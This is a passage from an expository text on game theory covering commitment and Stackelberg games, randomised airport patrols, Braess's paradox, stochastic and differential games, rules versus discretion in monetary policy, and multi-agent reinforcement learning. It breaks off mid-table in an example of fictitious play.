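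Schelling saw similar tactics in public life. Union leaders who want $2 an hour may stir up their members until the leaders would lose their jobs if they accepted $1.60. American diplomats can hold a position more firmly when Congress has fixed it by law and won't meet again in time to change it. He concedes that an observer can seldom tell whether negotiators limit their own options deliberately. Some players, such as governments that are free to change their policies later, would like to commit themselves but can't.

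### The best strategy to commit to

Commitment turns the leader's problem back into an ordinary optimisation. If b(s₁) is the follower's best response to the leader's strategy s₁, the leader solves

max over s₁ of u₁(s₁, b(s₁)).

The leading firm no longer has to guess the follower's output, because that output is now a known function of the leader's. The follower's problem is also simple, because the leader has already fixed its strategy. But the leader needs to know the follower's payoffs, and has to be right that the follower will act on them.

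Economists call such situations Stackelberg games, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who studied leading firms in the 1930s. The leader can often do better still by committing to a mixed strategy. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, gives this example, with the leader choosing the row:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose at once, up is dominant for the row player, so the column player chooses left and each gets 1. If the row player commits to down, the column player chooses right, and the row player gets 2. If the row player commits to down with probability 0.51 and up with probability 0.49, the column player's best response is still right, and the row player gets 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 3 = 2.49. She can get as close to 2.5 as she likes by moving the probabilities closer to one half.

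The column player has to see the probabilities but not the result of the draw. If he saw the result, he would play left whenever it was up, and the row player would do no better than by committing to down.

Finding the best mixture is much easier than finding an equilibrium. For each of the follower's actions, a linear program finds the leader's best mixture among those that make that action a best response. The leader then picks the best of these mixtures, and the whole procedure takes polynomial time.

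Committing to a single action can hurt a player. In matching pennies, a player who announces heads loses every time to an opponent who wants a mismatch. Committing to a mixed strategy avoids this danger. For two-player games, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2010) proves that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as her payoffs in the Nash and correlated equilibria of the game without commitment.

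Conitzer explains that this is plausible because the leader can always commit to the mixture she would use in her favourite Nash equilibrium. Every action the follower takes in that equilibrium is still a best response, so if he breaks ties in her favour, she gets at least her equilibrium payoff. In a two-player zero-sum game she can't get more, because her best commitment is a maximin strategy.

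### Randomised patrols at an airport

Police who guard an airport are natural leaders in this sense, since attackers can watch their patrols before deciding where to strike. Suppose one dog team guards two terminals. An attack on an unguarded terminal does damage of 9 at the first and 3 at the second, and an attack on a guarded terminal does none. If the team always guards the first terminal, an attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible strikes the second and does damage of 3. If the team chooses a terminal by tossing a coin, he strikes the first and does 4.5 on average. If it guards the first terminal with probability 3/4, an attack on either does only 2.25 on average. Randomising therefore helps only if the police set the odds according to how much damage an attack on each terminal would do. They can let an attacker learn these odds, as long as they keep each day's choice secret.

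The police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software based on this idea since August 2007, first to place vehicle checkpoints and then to assign dog teams to terminals. *Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, describes the program, called ARMOR. It lists the possible police schedules, up to 784 for the dog teams, and several types of attacker, each with its own payoffs and probability. It assumes that every type knows the probability of each schedule and picks the best target for itself, or doesn't attack. Given these responses, it computes the schedule probabilities that are best for the police and uses them to draw a schedule at random. Before this, the police had rotated checkpoints in a fixed order, which an attacker could learn.

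In calculations with the model's own payoffs, three dog teams scheduled by ARMOR did better than six assigned to terminals with equal probability. On a typical Friday, the police's expected payoff was 1.37 with the three teams and −1.47 with the six. But this comparison assumes that attackers behave as the model predicts.

Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010) report a partial test of that assumption in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*. In the laboratory, paid participants tried to steal treasure guarded by pirates, a disguised version of the airport problem. Some participants could observe the guards' odds perfectly, others imperfectly or not at all. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomisation in every condition, often by a wide margin. But newer schedules that exploited people's mistakes did better still against some participants, so planning for a perfectly rational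 attacker can make a schedule less effective against real people.

The record at the airport is weaker evidence. In January 2009, officers found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints. Pita and colleagues acknowledge that these arrests are not a controlled experiment, and a larger security budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once instead of one. The checkpoints are mainly meant to deter attacks, and nobody can count deterred attacks.

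The program's weakest assumption is that attackers see the odds exactly and respond in their own best interest, according to payoffs that security experts have estimated. An attacker's failure to see the odds may matter least. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of games between a defender and an attacker, the defender's best commitment is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker can't observe it, though this result doesn't directly cover an airport with several types of attacker. Errors in the payoffs are harder to dismiss. Taylor and colleagues found that multiplying the police's loss from a successful attack by four barely changed the checkpoint schedules, but they warn that other errors could change them a great deal.

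### A new road that slows everyone down

Extra options can also hurt everyone at once, even when no one moves first. The mathematician Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968 that a new road can make every driver's trip take longer. In a standard example, 4,000 drivers travel from one town to another by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow road, which takes n/100 minutes when n drivers use it, and a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route.

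In equilibrium, the drivers split evenly, because otherwise some would switch to the quieter route. Each narrow road then carries 2,000 drivers and takes 20 minutes, so every trip takes 65 minutes.

Now the authorities build a link from the end of the northern narrow road to the start of the southern one, and driving it takes no time. A driver can use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. Even with all 4,000 drivers on it, a narrow road takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for a wide one. Using both narrow roads is therefore a dominant strategy. When everyone does it, each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

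No driver can save time by going back to an old route, since that would take 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. If all the drivers agreed to ignore the link, the trip would take 65 minutes again, but any one of them could then break the agreement and arrive in about 40. The drivers are in the same position as the strangers on the game show.

The new road would be harmless to a single planner who could direct every driver, since she could leave it empty. She could even lower the average trip to 64.7 minutes by sending 500 drivers over the link and dividing the rest between the old routes. But those 500 would take 45 minutes and everyone else 67.5, so the others would want to join them.

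### The price of anarchy

In 1999, the computer scientists Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou proposed a measure of how much a group loses when its members each pursue their own interests. The measure, now called the price of anarchy, is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost a planner could achieve. This ratio is 80/64.7, or about 1.24, with the link in place. It is 1 without the link, because a planner could then do no better than the even split.

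Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy is at most 4/3 in any road network with many drivers who each add negligible traffic, if the travel time on each road is a constant plus a multiple of its traffic. The bound also limits how much a new link can lengthen trips in Braess's paradox. A planner could leave the link unused and keep the old average travel time, so the average trip in the new equilibrium is at most a third longer than before.

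Two parallel roads are enough to reach the bound. Suppose one always takes 60 minutes and the other takes 60 minutes times the fraction of drivers who use it. The second is never slower, so everyone takes it and spends 60 minutes. A planner would send half the drivers down each road, for an average of (60 + 30)/2 = 45 minutes. The average trip is therefore 60/45 = 4/3 times as long when drivers choose for themselves.

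The bound depends on delays growing in proportion to traffic. If the second road instead takes 60 minutes times the tenth power of the fraction, it stays fast until it is nearly full. Everyone still takes it and spends 60 minutes. But a planner who sent about 21% of the drivers to the other road could cut the average to about 17 minutes, so the price of anarchy is about 3.5. The price of anarchy grows without limit as the power increases.

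## What happens to planning over time when several parties steer?

The machine's owner could plan over many weeks by working out what each condition of the machine was worth, but only because nobody else decided what happened next. When several players act on the same changing situation, each player's plan depends on what the others will do later, which may depend on the situation that player leaves them in.

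### Schedules and rules

Engineers use optimal control theory to find the best way to steer a system, such as a rocket or a chemical plant, over time. An open-loop plan fixes every action in advance, while in a closed-loop plan each action depends on the system's current state.

If one person decides and nothing is random, the best schedule and the best rule give the same result. She can predict which states the rule will lead to, list the actions it prescribes, and follow the list. The machine's owner needs a rule only because breakdowns are random.

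With several players, schedules fixed in advance and rules that respond to current conditions can lead to different results even when nothing is random. Suppose you and a rival fish in the same lake. If her catch for each year is fixed in advance, any extra fish you leave are still there for you next year. If her rule is to catch a third of whatever is there, she will take 10 of every 30 extra fish you leave, so you have less reason to hold back. She also has less reason to hold back if you follow a similar rule.

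Games in which players steer a system continuously are called differential games. Early work on them mostly dealt with pursuit and evasion, where the players' interests are directly opposed. Starr and Ho (1969), in *Nonzero-sum differential games*, extended the theory to players whose interests only partly conflict, and remarked that it was no longer obvious what conditions a solution should satisfy.

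Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, identifies the source of the difference between schedules and rules. To plan well, player i needs to know how a small change in the state affects his remaining cost. When the others follow rules, the equation for this effect contains an extra term:

Σ over other players j of (∂H_i/∂u_j) × (∂ψ_j/∂x).

Here x is the state, u_j is player j's action and ψ_j is the rule j uses to choose it. H_i combines player i's current cost with the cost of the state's direction of motion. The first factor measures how much j's action matters to i, and the second measures how strongly j's action responds to the state.

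With one player, there is nothing to sum. If the others follow schedules, the second factor is zero. In a two-player zero-sum game, the first factor is zero because the opponent has chosen the action that hurts i most. A small change in that action therefore has no first-order effect on i. In general-sum games, the term is usually nonzero.

It also makes the equations hard to solve. Bressan's *Noncooperative Differential Games* shows that when the state has more than one dimension, the equations for equilibrium rules are typically unstable, meaning that tiny changes in the data can change the solution enormously. Researchers therefore mostly study such rules in games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

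### A game in two stages

A companion paper, *On Some Further Properties of Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Starr and Ho, 1968), illustrates the difference with a much simpler game. In each of two stages, both players choose A or B at the same time. Their choices in the first stage determine which of three states they start the second stage in. Each player wants to minimize their own total cost.

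If the players can see the state, they can work backwards. Each of the three states has a single equilibrium for the second stage. Adding its costs to those of the first stage gives these totals, with the first player's cost listed first:

| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First player: B | 3, 2 | 5, 3 |

A gives the first player a smaller loss than B whatever the second player does, and the second player's best response to A is B. Each player therefore has a loss of 4 in the closed-loop equilibrium.

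Now suppose both players must fix their two moves in advance. The only equilibrium is for the first player to choose B twice and the second to choose A twice. The first player then pays 3 and the second pays 2, so both do better than when they could see the state.

With closed-loop rules, this outcome fails because he would switch his first move to A. In the state that follows, both players choose B in equilibrium, which lowers his total to 2. But if she has committed to A in both stages, she will not choose B there, and he can't get his total below 3. Sticking to A in that state would be a mistake for her, but she never has to make it, because knowing that she would keeps him from going there.

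The principle of optimality fails here. A single decision maker can discard inferior continuations and work backwards, because the rest of an optimal plan is optimal from whatever state the plan has reached. In the two-stage game, however, discarding the second player's inferior continuation rules out the better outcome, which depends on it.

Starr and Ho's other example is a single game played twice, with these costs each time:

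| | Second player: A | Second player: B |
|---|---|---|
| First player: A | 0, 5 | 4, 4 |
| First player: B | 9, 9 | 5, 0 |

A is dominant for the first player and B for the second, so each pays 4 per round and 8 in total. In a single round, no other outcome is better for both. Over two rounds, though, each would pay only 5 in total if both chose A in the first round and B in the second. The second player would have to pay 5 first and trust the first player to choose B in the last round, when choosing A would save him 1 and bring her total to 9. Checking each round separately would therefore miss that both players could pay less over the two rounds.

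Starr and Ho conclude that such games have "no single satisfactory definition" of optimality. Equilibrium suits players who can't make binding agreements. When agreements are possible, a suitable outcome is one that no player can improve on without hurting another. A player who doesn't know how the others reason might prefer to limit their own worst possible loss. An analyst who chooses equilibrium still has to specify whether the players can see the state. Starr warns against "the mistake of calling a Nash solution 'optimal'".

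### Shapley's equation

In two-player zero-sum games, backward reasoning works almost as well as it does for one player. Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) introduced what Solan and Vieille's *Stochastic games* (2015) describes as the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game is a Markov decision process with several players, each with their own rewards. The current state and all the players' actions determine the rewards and the probability of each possible next state.

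For two players with opposed interests, Shapley replaced the maximum in the Bellman equation with a minimax value:

V(s) = val of the matrix with entries r(s, a, b) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′).

The matrix has a row for each of the first player's actions a and a column for each of the second player's actions b. Each entry is the first player's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and "val" is the minimax value of the matrix.

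Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, gives an example with two states. In the first, the players play matching pennies, which has a value of 0. In the second, they play a game that is worth 1 to the first player:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 | 3 |
| Bottom | 2 | −1 |

After each round the players move to the other state, whatever they did. With γ = 0.9, the values satisfy V(1) = 0.9 V(2) and V(2) = 1 + 0.9 V(1), so V(1) ≈ 4.74 and V(2) ≈ 5.26.

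The future affects play when the actions influence the next state. Suppose the players leave the first state only if both pennies show heads. Two heads then give the first player a penny and also take him to the state that favours him. The values become V(1) = 1.59 and V(2) = 2.43, and each player shows heads 42% of the time instead of half, even though the pennies themselves are as fair as before.

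Repeated substitution solves Shapley's equation too. Changing each entry of a matrix by at most some amount changes its minimax value by at most that amount, so the errors shrink each round, as they do with one player. Both players have optimal policies that depend only on the current state, though they may have to randomise.

### Why "the equilibrium value" is not enough

In 1964, Arlington Fink and Masayuki Takahashi independently proved that every finite discounted stochastic game, with any number of players and any payoffs, has a Markov equilibrium. This is an equilibrium in stationary policies, which depend only on the current state. A natural way to look for one would be to replace "val" in Shapley's equation with the equilibrium value of each state's game.

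But a general-sum game often has no single equilibrium value. Suppose the wife can either stay at home, which is worth 1.5 to her, or go out and play the film game. Going out is worth 2, 1 or 2/3 to her, depending on the equilibrium, so she can't decide whether to go without knowing which equilibrium the couple will play.

A rule for choosing among equilibria removes the ambiguity but can still prevent the guesses from converging. In the stag hunt, for example, the rule might pick the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a hare is worth 2.49, both hunters hunt stag and get 5 each. If it is worth 2.51, both hunt hare and get 2.51 each. An error of 0.02 in one estimate then becomes an error of about 2.5 in the next, whereas in Shapley's equation errors can only shrink.

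### A game that goes round in circles

Even knowing exactly what each action is worth may not be enough to find an equilibrium. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, in *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games*, prove this with a game in which only one player at a time has a choice. The player whose turn it is can keep the turn or send it to the other player. The discount factor is 0.75, and each round pays these rewards:

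| Whose turn | Action | First player's reward | Second player's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First player | Keep | 1 | 0 |
| First player | Send | 0 | 3 |
| Second player | Keep | 3 | 1 |
| Second player | Send | 0 | 0 |

Nobody hides anything in this game, yet it has no equilibrium in stationary policies without randomness:

- If she always keeps, he should send, which is worth 9 to him, compared with 4 for keeping.
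- If he always sends, she should send too, which is worth 5.14 to her, compared with 4.
- If she always sends, he should keep, which is worth 4, compared with 0.
- If he always keeps, she should keep as well, which is worth 4, compared with 0. Then he should send again.

This is the circle in which Holmes and Moriarty were caught, except that here each player sees every move. In the only stationary equilibrium, he sends with probability 2/3 and she sends with probability 5/12. Each action then has the following total worth, counting its immediate reward and the discounted value of what follows:

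| Action | Worth to the first player | Worth to the second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player keeps | 4 | 4 |
| First player sends | 4 | 6 |
| Second player keeps | 7 | 4 |
| Second player sends | 3 | 4 |

A lone decision maker with such a table would pick the action worth most to her. Here each player's two actions are worth the same to that player, and the table doesn't show the probabilities with which the players must choose them to be in equilibrium.

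Suppose we add 0.25 to his rewards when he sends and when she keeps, and to her rewards when he keeps and when she sends. In the new game, each player sends with probability 1/2 in equilibrium, but all eight numbers in the table of totals stay the same. Zinkevich and colleagues prove that every game of this kind can be paired with another that has the same totals but different equilibrium policies. A method that computes these totals and derives stationary policies from them alone must therefore fail in at least one game of each pair.

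Repeated substitution doesn't find the stationary equilibrium either. If we start from zero and always let the player with the turn take the better action, the procedure settles into a cycle of five rounds:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player, if it is his turn | Keep | Keep | Keep | Send | Send |
| Second player, if it is her turn | Keep | Keep | Send | Send | Keep |

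The cycle is an equilibrium, because neither player gains by departing from the timetable if the other follows it. Zinkevich and colleagues call this a cyclic equilibrium. Whoever has the turn also expects more than the 4 they would get in the stationary equilibrium. In tests on random games with simultaneous moves, one version of the procedure reached a cyclic equilibrium about 99% of the time. In 26% of the largest games, none of the versions they tried reached a stationary equilibrium.

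The players still have to agree on which round of the cycle comes first, a coordination problem that a lone planner would not face. Some games have only cyclic equilibria. *Cyclic Markov Equilibria in Stochastic Games* (Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze, 1997) describes one with three players who care about their long-run average rewards.

### The price of ignoring the clock

An ordinary game is a stochastic game with one state, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium in a stochastic game is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an ordinary game. Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are both easy to find in ordinary games. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, players must decide whether to follow their recommendations before hearing them.

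With several states, this advantage disappears. Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang (2022), in *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games*, proved that finding even an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. The problem remains hard even with only two players who take turns, and with the discount factor and margin of error fixed. Their proof covers equilibria that hold from every starting state. For equilibria that need to hold only on average over the starting states, it relies on the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture. OpenAI has since announced a proof of that conjecture.

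The difficulty comes from requiring the policies to be stationary. If they can also depend on how many rounds have passed, we can pick a distant final round, find a coarse correlated equilibrium for each state in that round, and work backwards. Discounting makes whatever happens after that round negligible. A lone decision maker has an optimal policy that is both stationary and easy to compute.

*The Complexity of Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford, 2022) shows that finding a stationary Nash equilibrium belongs to PPAD, so by that measure games with many states are no harder than games with one. The paper also identifies a class of turn-taking games with special rewards that is solvable in polynomial time.

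Hansen and Nie (2025) proved in *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria in Discounted Perfect Information Stochastic Games* that finding an exact stationary equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players who take turns. The problem remains hard even if each player may miss their best payoff by up to about 0.0006, with rewards between 0 and 1. If the numbers describing such a two-player game are rational, it always has an equilibrium with rational probabilities. With three players, the only stationary equilibrium may involve irrational numbers. With four, finding one is at least as hard as deciding whether a sum of square roots exceeds a given whole number, a problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

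Another approach is to change what counts as an equilibrium. *Convergent Q-Learning for Infinite-Horizon General-Sum Markov Games through Behavioral Economics* (2025) assumes that players dislike risk and sometimes make mistakes. Under suitable conditions, each state's game then has a single equilibrium, and repeated substitution converges as it does in Shapley's equation. This helps only if the real players are like that. Garrido-Merchán wrote in November 2026 that, for general-sum games as usually defined, "there is no canonical multi-agent Bellman operator".

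### A government that people can anticipate

The same problem arises when one player is a government and the others are its citizens. By the 1970s, many economists wanted to manage the economy with optimal control theory. Kydland and Prescott (1977) objected in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that an economic planner is dealing with people who reason about what the government will do next, rather than with nature.

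Two periods are enough for their argument. The government makes decisions d₁ and d₂, and people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Everyone agrees on a measure S of how good the result is. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on what they expect d₂ to be.

When the second period arrives, x₁ is in the past, and the government picks the best d₂ given what people have already done. But a government that could fix d₂ at the start would also take this effect into account:

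∂x₁/∂d₂ × (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ × ∂x₂/∂x₁).

The first factor is how much people's early decisions respond to the later policy, and the bracket is how much those decisions matter to society. Unless one of them is zero, the plan that was best at the start is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out. Economists call this time inconsistency.

Kydland and Prescott give the example of houses on a flood plain. Suppose that building there gains people 30, floods would do 150 of damage, and dams to prevent it cost 100. Once the houses exist, the government should build the dams. People know this, so they build the houses, and society loses 70. If the government could commit to building no dams, nobody would live there and society would lose nothing. Patents raise the same problem. Once someone has invented a drug, letting everyone make it would be best, but if the government did that, people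 would invent fewer drugs.

This problem can arise even when the government is not short-sighted and wants the same things as its citizens. Stokey (2003) stresses in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that it arises even in a society of identical households. In the flood plain, each builder gains from the dams while everyone shares the cost, much as each driver in Braess's network gains from using a link that slows everyone down.

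### Inflation

Kydland and Prescott's main example is monetary policy. In their model, unemployment u depends on the difference between expected inflation xᵉ and actual inflation x:

u = u* + λ(xᵉ − x).

Here u* is the natural rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. This relationship can arise because firms and workers agree on wages in advance. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour is cheap relative to what firms can charge, so they hire more people.

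Kydland and Prescott solve the model with a diagram, but numbers make it easier to follow. Suppose the natural rate is 6%, λ is 0.5, and society's loss is x² + u². A government that takes expectations as given minimises this by setting 2x − 2λu = 0, so x = 0.5u. The result depends on what people expect:

| Expected inflation | Inflation the government chooses | Unemployment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
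| 0 | 2.4 | 4.8 | 28.8 |
| 2.4 | 2.88 | 5.76 | 41.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 45 |

If people expect no inflation, the government can lower unemployment by surprising them. But people who understand this won't expect zero inflation. The only expectation that proves correct is 3% inflation, and then unemployment is 6% anyway. If the government could bind itself to zero inflation, unemployment would still be 6%, but the loss would fall from 45 to 36.

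Once people expect 3%, 3% is the government's best choice, so it isn't making a mistake at any point. Like the firm that could still revise its output after its rival had chosen, the government would do better without the freedom to revise.

How far the argument applies depends on how people form expectations. Kydland and Prescott accept that control theory would be appropriate if people only extrapolated from past prices, because expectations would then be part of the state and the public would be a fixed environment. But they argue that a new government with different priorities changes expectations at once. The argument doesn't require people to predict policy perfectly. Surveys had found systematic errors in firms' forecasts, but Kydland and Prescott doubt the measurements and think firms would correct such errors once they learned of them.

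### The Lucas critique

Economists can estimate from data how people respond to policy, without using this theory. But Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such estimates don't reliably predict the effects of a new policy, because people formed their habits of response under the old one.

Suppose people in the model expect 3% inflation, while actual inflation varies by chance around that level. The data will fit u = 7.5 − 0.5x. Someone who trusts this equation will predict that 7% inflation would reduce unemployment to 4%. But once people see that the government is aiming for 7%, they expect 7%, and unemployment returns to 6%. The equation described the past accurately but was a poor guide to the effect of the new policy, as was the patrol rate the legislator relied on when raising the fine.

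Economists can re-estimate the equation after each change of policy and then choose the best policy again. Kydland and Prescott tried this in several models. In most of them, the process settled on a policy that was best given current expectations but worse than what the government could have achieved by committing to a policy in advance. In others, it never settled, and attempts to stabilise the economy made it less stable.

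When people's expectations are rational, a government can't plan optimally by choosing the best action at each date while treating those expectations as given. But if it can bind itself, it is the leader in a Stackelberg game and can still optimise over the rules it might announce. Kydland and Prescott's conclusion that "there is no way control theory can be made applicable" in this case is therefore too strong.

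### Rules, delegation and reputation

The most direct remedy is a binding rule. Fischer (1988) recounts that until 1977, supporters of monetary rules had no good answer to the objection that a government with discretion could adopt the rule's policy anyway if it was a good one. The answer came from time inconsistency, since people respond differently to a government that is free to change its mind.

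A rule can be too rigid, however. Suppose that after people have formed their expectations, a shock raises or lowers unemployment by 4 points or so (more exactly, the shocks have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 4). The expected losses are then:

| Who sets inflation | Average inflation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| A government with discretion | 3 | 57.8 |
| A rule of zero inflation | 0 | 52.0 |
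| A central banker who gives inflation three times as much weight as society does | 1 | 51.0 |
| A rule that adds 0.4 points of inflation for each point of the shock | 0 | 48.8 |

The flexible rule is best, but someone would have to define every kind of shock in advance and measure it in a way that nobody could dispute. Otherwise the government could call any rise in unemployment a shock.

The central banker in the table represents delegation, which the economist Kenneth Rogoff proposed in 1985. She dislikes inflation more than society does, so people expect lower inflation under her, but she still responds to shocks. If the shocks were smaller, she would do worse than the zero-inflation rule, and the government should appoint someone stricter. Delegation works only if the government can't easily overrule or replace her. The government will want to do so when unemployment is high, just as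 Schelling's seller would want to buy off the third party who held the buyer's bet.

A government that can't bind itself may still keep its promises in order to protect its reputation. Robert Barro and David Gordon analysed this possibility in 1983. Suppose people normally expect zero inflation, but expect 3% for a year after any surprise. By surprising them, the government reduces its loss from 36 to 28.8, a gain of 7.2. The next year its loss is 45 instead of 36, an increase of 9. It should therefore keep its promise if its discount factor is above 0.8. If people never trusted it again, a discount factor above 0.44 would be enough.

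A government that knows it is in its last year has no such reason to keep its promise. People who realise this will expect 3% that year whatever happens before, so the government has no reputation to protect in the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. Reputation therefore works only if the future has no known end or people are unsure what the government wants.

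It also requires the public to start with the right expectations. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the threat of permanent distrust, any steady inflation rate from 0% to 3% can be an equilibrium. People may expect 2% even if the government would like zero, and delivering less would then raise unemployment until they changed their minds.

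## Can a player learn the best strategy while the others are learning too?

The owner of the machine could have found her best policy without knowing how often machines fail. One way is Q-learning, which the computer scientist Christopher Watkins devised in 1989. She keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, meaning the total payoff she expects from taking a in s and choosing well from then on. Each week she takes an action, receives a reward r, sees the next state s′ and revises one entry:

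Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ].

The bracket is the target, and the learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards it. Suppose α is 0.1 and she estimates that maintaining a running machine is worth 500, her highest estimate for that state. If the machine runs all week, she earns 65 after costs, so the target is 65 + 0.9 × 500 = 515 and the estimate rises to 501.5. After a breakdown the target would be much lower, but the chance of a breakdown never changes, so the high and low targets average out. Watkins and Peter Dayan proved in 1992 that the estimates converge to the true values if she keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

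### Adding a second learner

Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, start from the simplest way to extend this to several players, which is to give the same formula an index i for the player:

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) + α [ rᵢ(s, a) + γ max over aᵢ′ of Qᵢ(s′, aᵢ′) ].

The reward rᵢ depends on the joint action a, but the table has entries only for player i's own action aᵢ, so the learner treats everyone else as a passive part of the environment. Shoham and colleagues see two mistakes in this. First, the value of an action depends on what the others do, which the table leaves out. Second, player i can't count on getting the maximum in the next state, because the others' actions also affect what happens there.

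In the film game, suppose the wife considers only each evening's payoff. If her husband goes to *Lethal Weapon* with probability h, then *Lethal Weapon* is worth 2h to her and *Wondrous Love* is worth 1 − h. While h is 0.5, her estimates approach 1 and 0.5. But he is learning too. If h drops to 0.2, the true values become 0.4 and 0.8, so her best choice changes from *Lethal Weapon* to *Wondrous Love*.

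How soon she notices depends on α. The convergence proof requires α to shrink, so that her estimates average over more and more past evenings. If she has been to *Lethal Weapon* 100 times and gives every visit equal weight, she will go another 500 times before its average falls to 0.5, because the average still includes the evenings before her husband changed his behavior. If she keeps α large instead, her estimates keep up with his behavior but never settle, and he has to learn again whenever she changes her choices. The proof doesn't apply in either case, because it assumes that the target's average changes only when the estimates do. Researchers call this problem non-stationarity.

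### Putting an equilibrium into the update

In 1994, Littman proposed a fix for two-player zero-sum games, called minimax-Q, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*. The table has an entry Q(s, a, b) for each state s and pair of actions a and b, and the target uses the minimax value of the matrix of entries for state s′ instead of the maximum. This turns Shapley's equation for stochastic games into a learning rule, just as Q-learning does with the Bellman equation.

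Littman tested it on a simple version of soccer, played on a grid of four squares by five. He trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. One of each pair learned against an opponent that moved at random, and the other against a second learner of the same kind. He then froze the four policies and tested them. For the hardest test, he used Q-learning to train a new challenger against each frozen policy:

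| Method | Trained against | Games won against a random player | Against a hand-written program | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random player | 99.3% | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Another learner | 99.3% | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random player | 99.4% | 26.1% | 0% |
| Q-learning | Another learner | 99.5% | 76.3% | 0% |

The Q-learned policies never scored against their challengers, because Q-learning produces policies without randomness and in this game every predictable attack has a perfect defence. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even, but a million steps were not enough for them to converge. Their cautious play also made them slower to win against a weak opponent. In 100,000 steps against the random player, the policy that Q-learning had trained on that player completed 11,300 games and won nearly all of them, while its minimax-Q counterpart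 completed 6,500.

In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he couldn't prove at the time that minimax-Q converges. He later proved it with Csaba Szepesvári. The proof relies on errors shrinking under Shapley's equation, a property special to zero-sum games.

For general-sum games, Junling Hu and Michael Wellman proposed Nash-Q in 1998. The learner keeps a table for every player, treats the entries for the next state as the payoffs of an ordinary game, and uses its own payoff in a Nash equilibrium of that game as the value of the state. It therefore has to observe the others' rewards as well as their actions, and it has to pick an equilibrium. *Convergence Problems of General-Sum Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* gave a counterexample to a step in the first convergence proof and introduced stronger assumptions under which the step holds. The revised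 proof requires every intermediate game to have either an outcome that is best for all the players at once or a saddle point, where, as in a zero-sum equilibrium, no player is hurt if the others deviate. Shoham and colleagues consider this condition extremely unlikely to hold at every step of learning and hard to check in advance.

The method can work even where the proof doesn't apply. In *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Hu and Wellman (2003) tried it on two grid games that violate the proof's condition. It always converged in the game with one set of equilibrium values, but sometimes failed to converge in the game with three. In both games, learners using the method were more likely than ordinary Q-learners to find a pair of routes that was best for both.

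Even with correct values, a player may not know how to act. If there are several equilibria, the players still need to choose the same one, and Shoham and colleagues ask why anyone would use learning to coordinate if the method already requires coordination. Zinkevich and colleagues showed with their turn-taking game that the values may not determine the equilibrium policies. Littman himself now doubts whether the general-sum problem "can be meaningfully solved".

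### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, an older method that George Brown proposed in 1951, each player assumes that the opponent draws actions from a fixed distribution, estimates it from how often the opponent has chosen each action, and plays a best response. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies converge to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but convergence can be very slow. *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, by Daskalakis and Pan, describes games with n actions in which, for some ways of breaking ties, the error after t rounds shrinks only at the rate t^(−1/n). With ten actions, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

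Shapley showed in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games* (1964) that fictitious play can fail to converge in general-sum games. *Fictitious play in 3 × 3 games* (van Strien and Sparrow, 2011) describes his example as a game in which one player wants to copy the other, who wants to stay one step ahead. Suppose an imitator and a trendsetter each wear red, green or blue every day. The imitator gets 1 if the colours match. The trendsetter gets 1 for wearing the colour that follows the imitator's in the order red, green, blue, then red again. Each gets 0 otherwise. In the only equilibrium, both choose each colour with probability 1/3, and each earns 1/3 on average.

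Under fictitious play, the imitator wears whatever the trendsetter has worn most often, and the trendsetter wears the colour after the imitator's most frequent one. If both start in red and keep their current colour when there is a tie, this happens:

| Days | Imitator | Trendsetter | Who gets the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red | Red | Imitator |
| 2–3 | Red | Green | Trendsetter |
| 4–7 | Green | Green | Imitator |
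| 8–14 | Green | Blue | Trendsetter |
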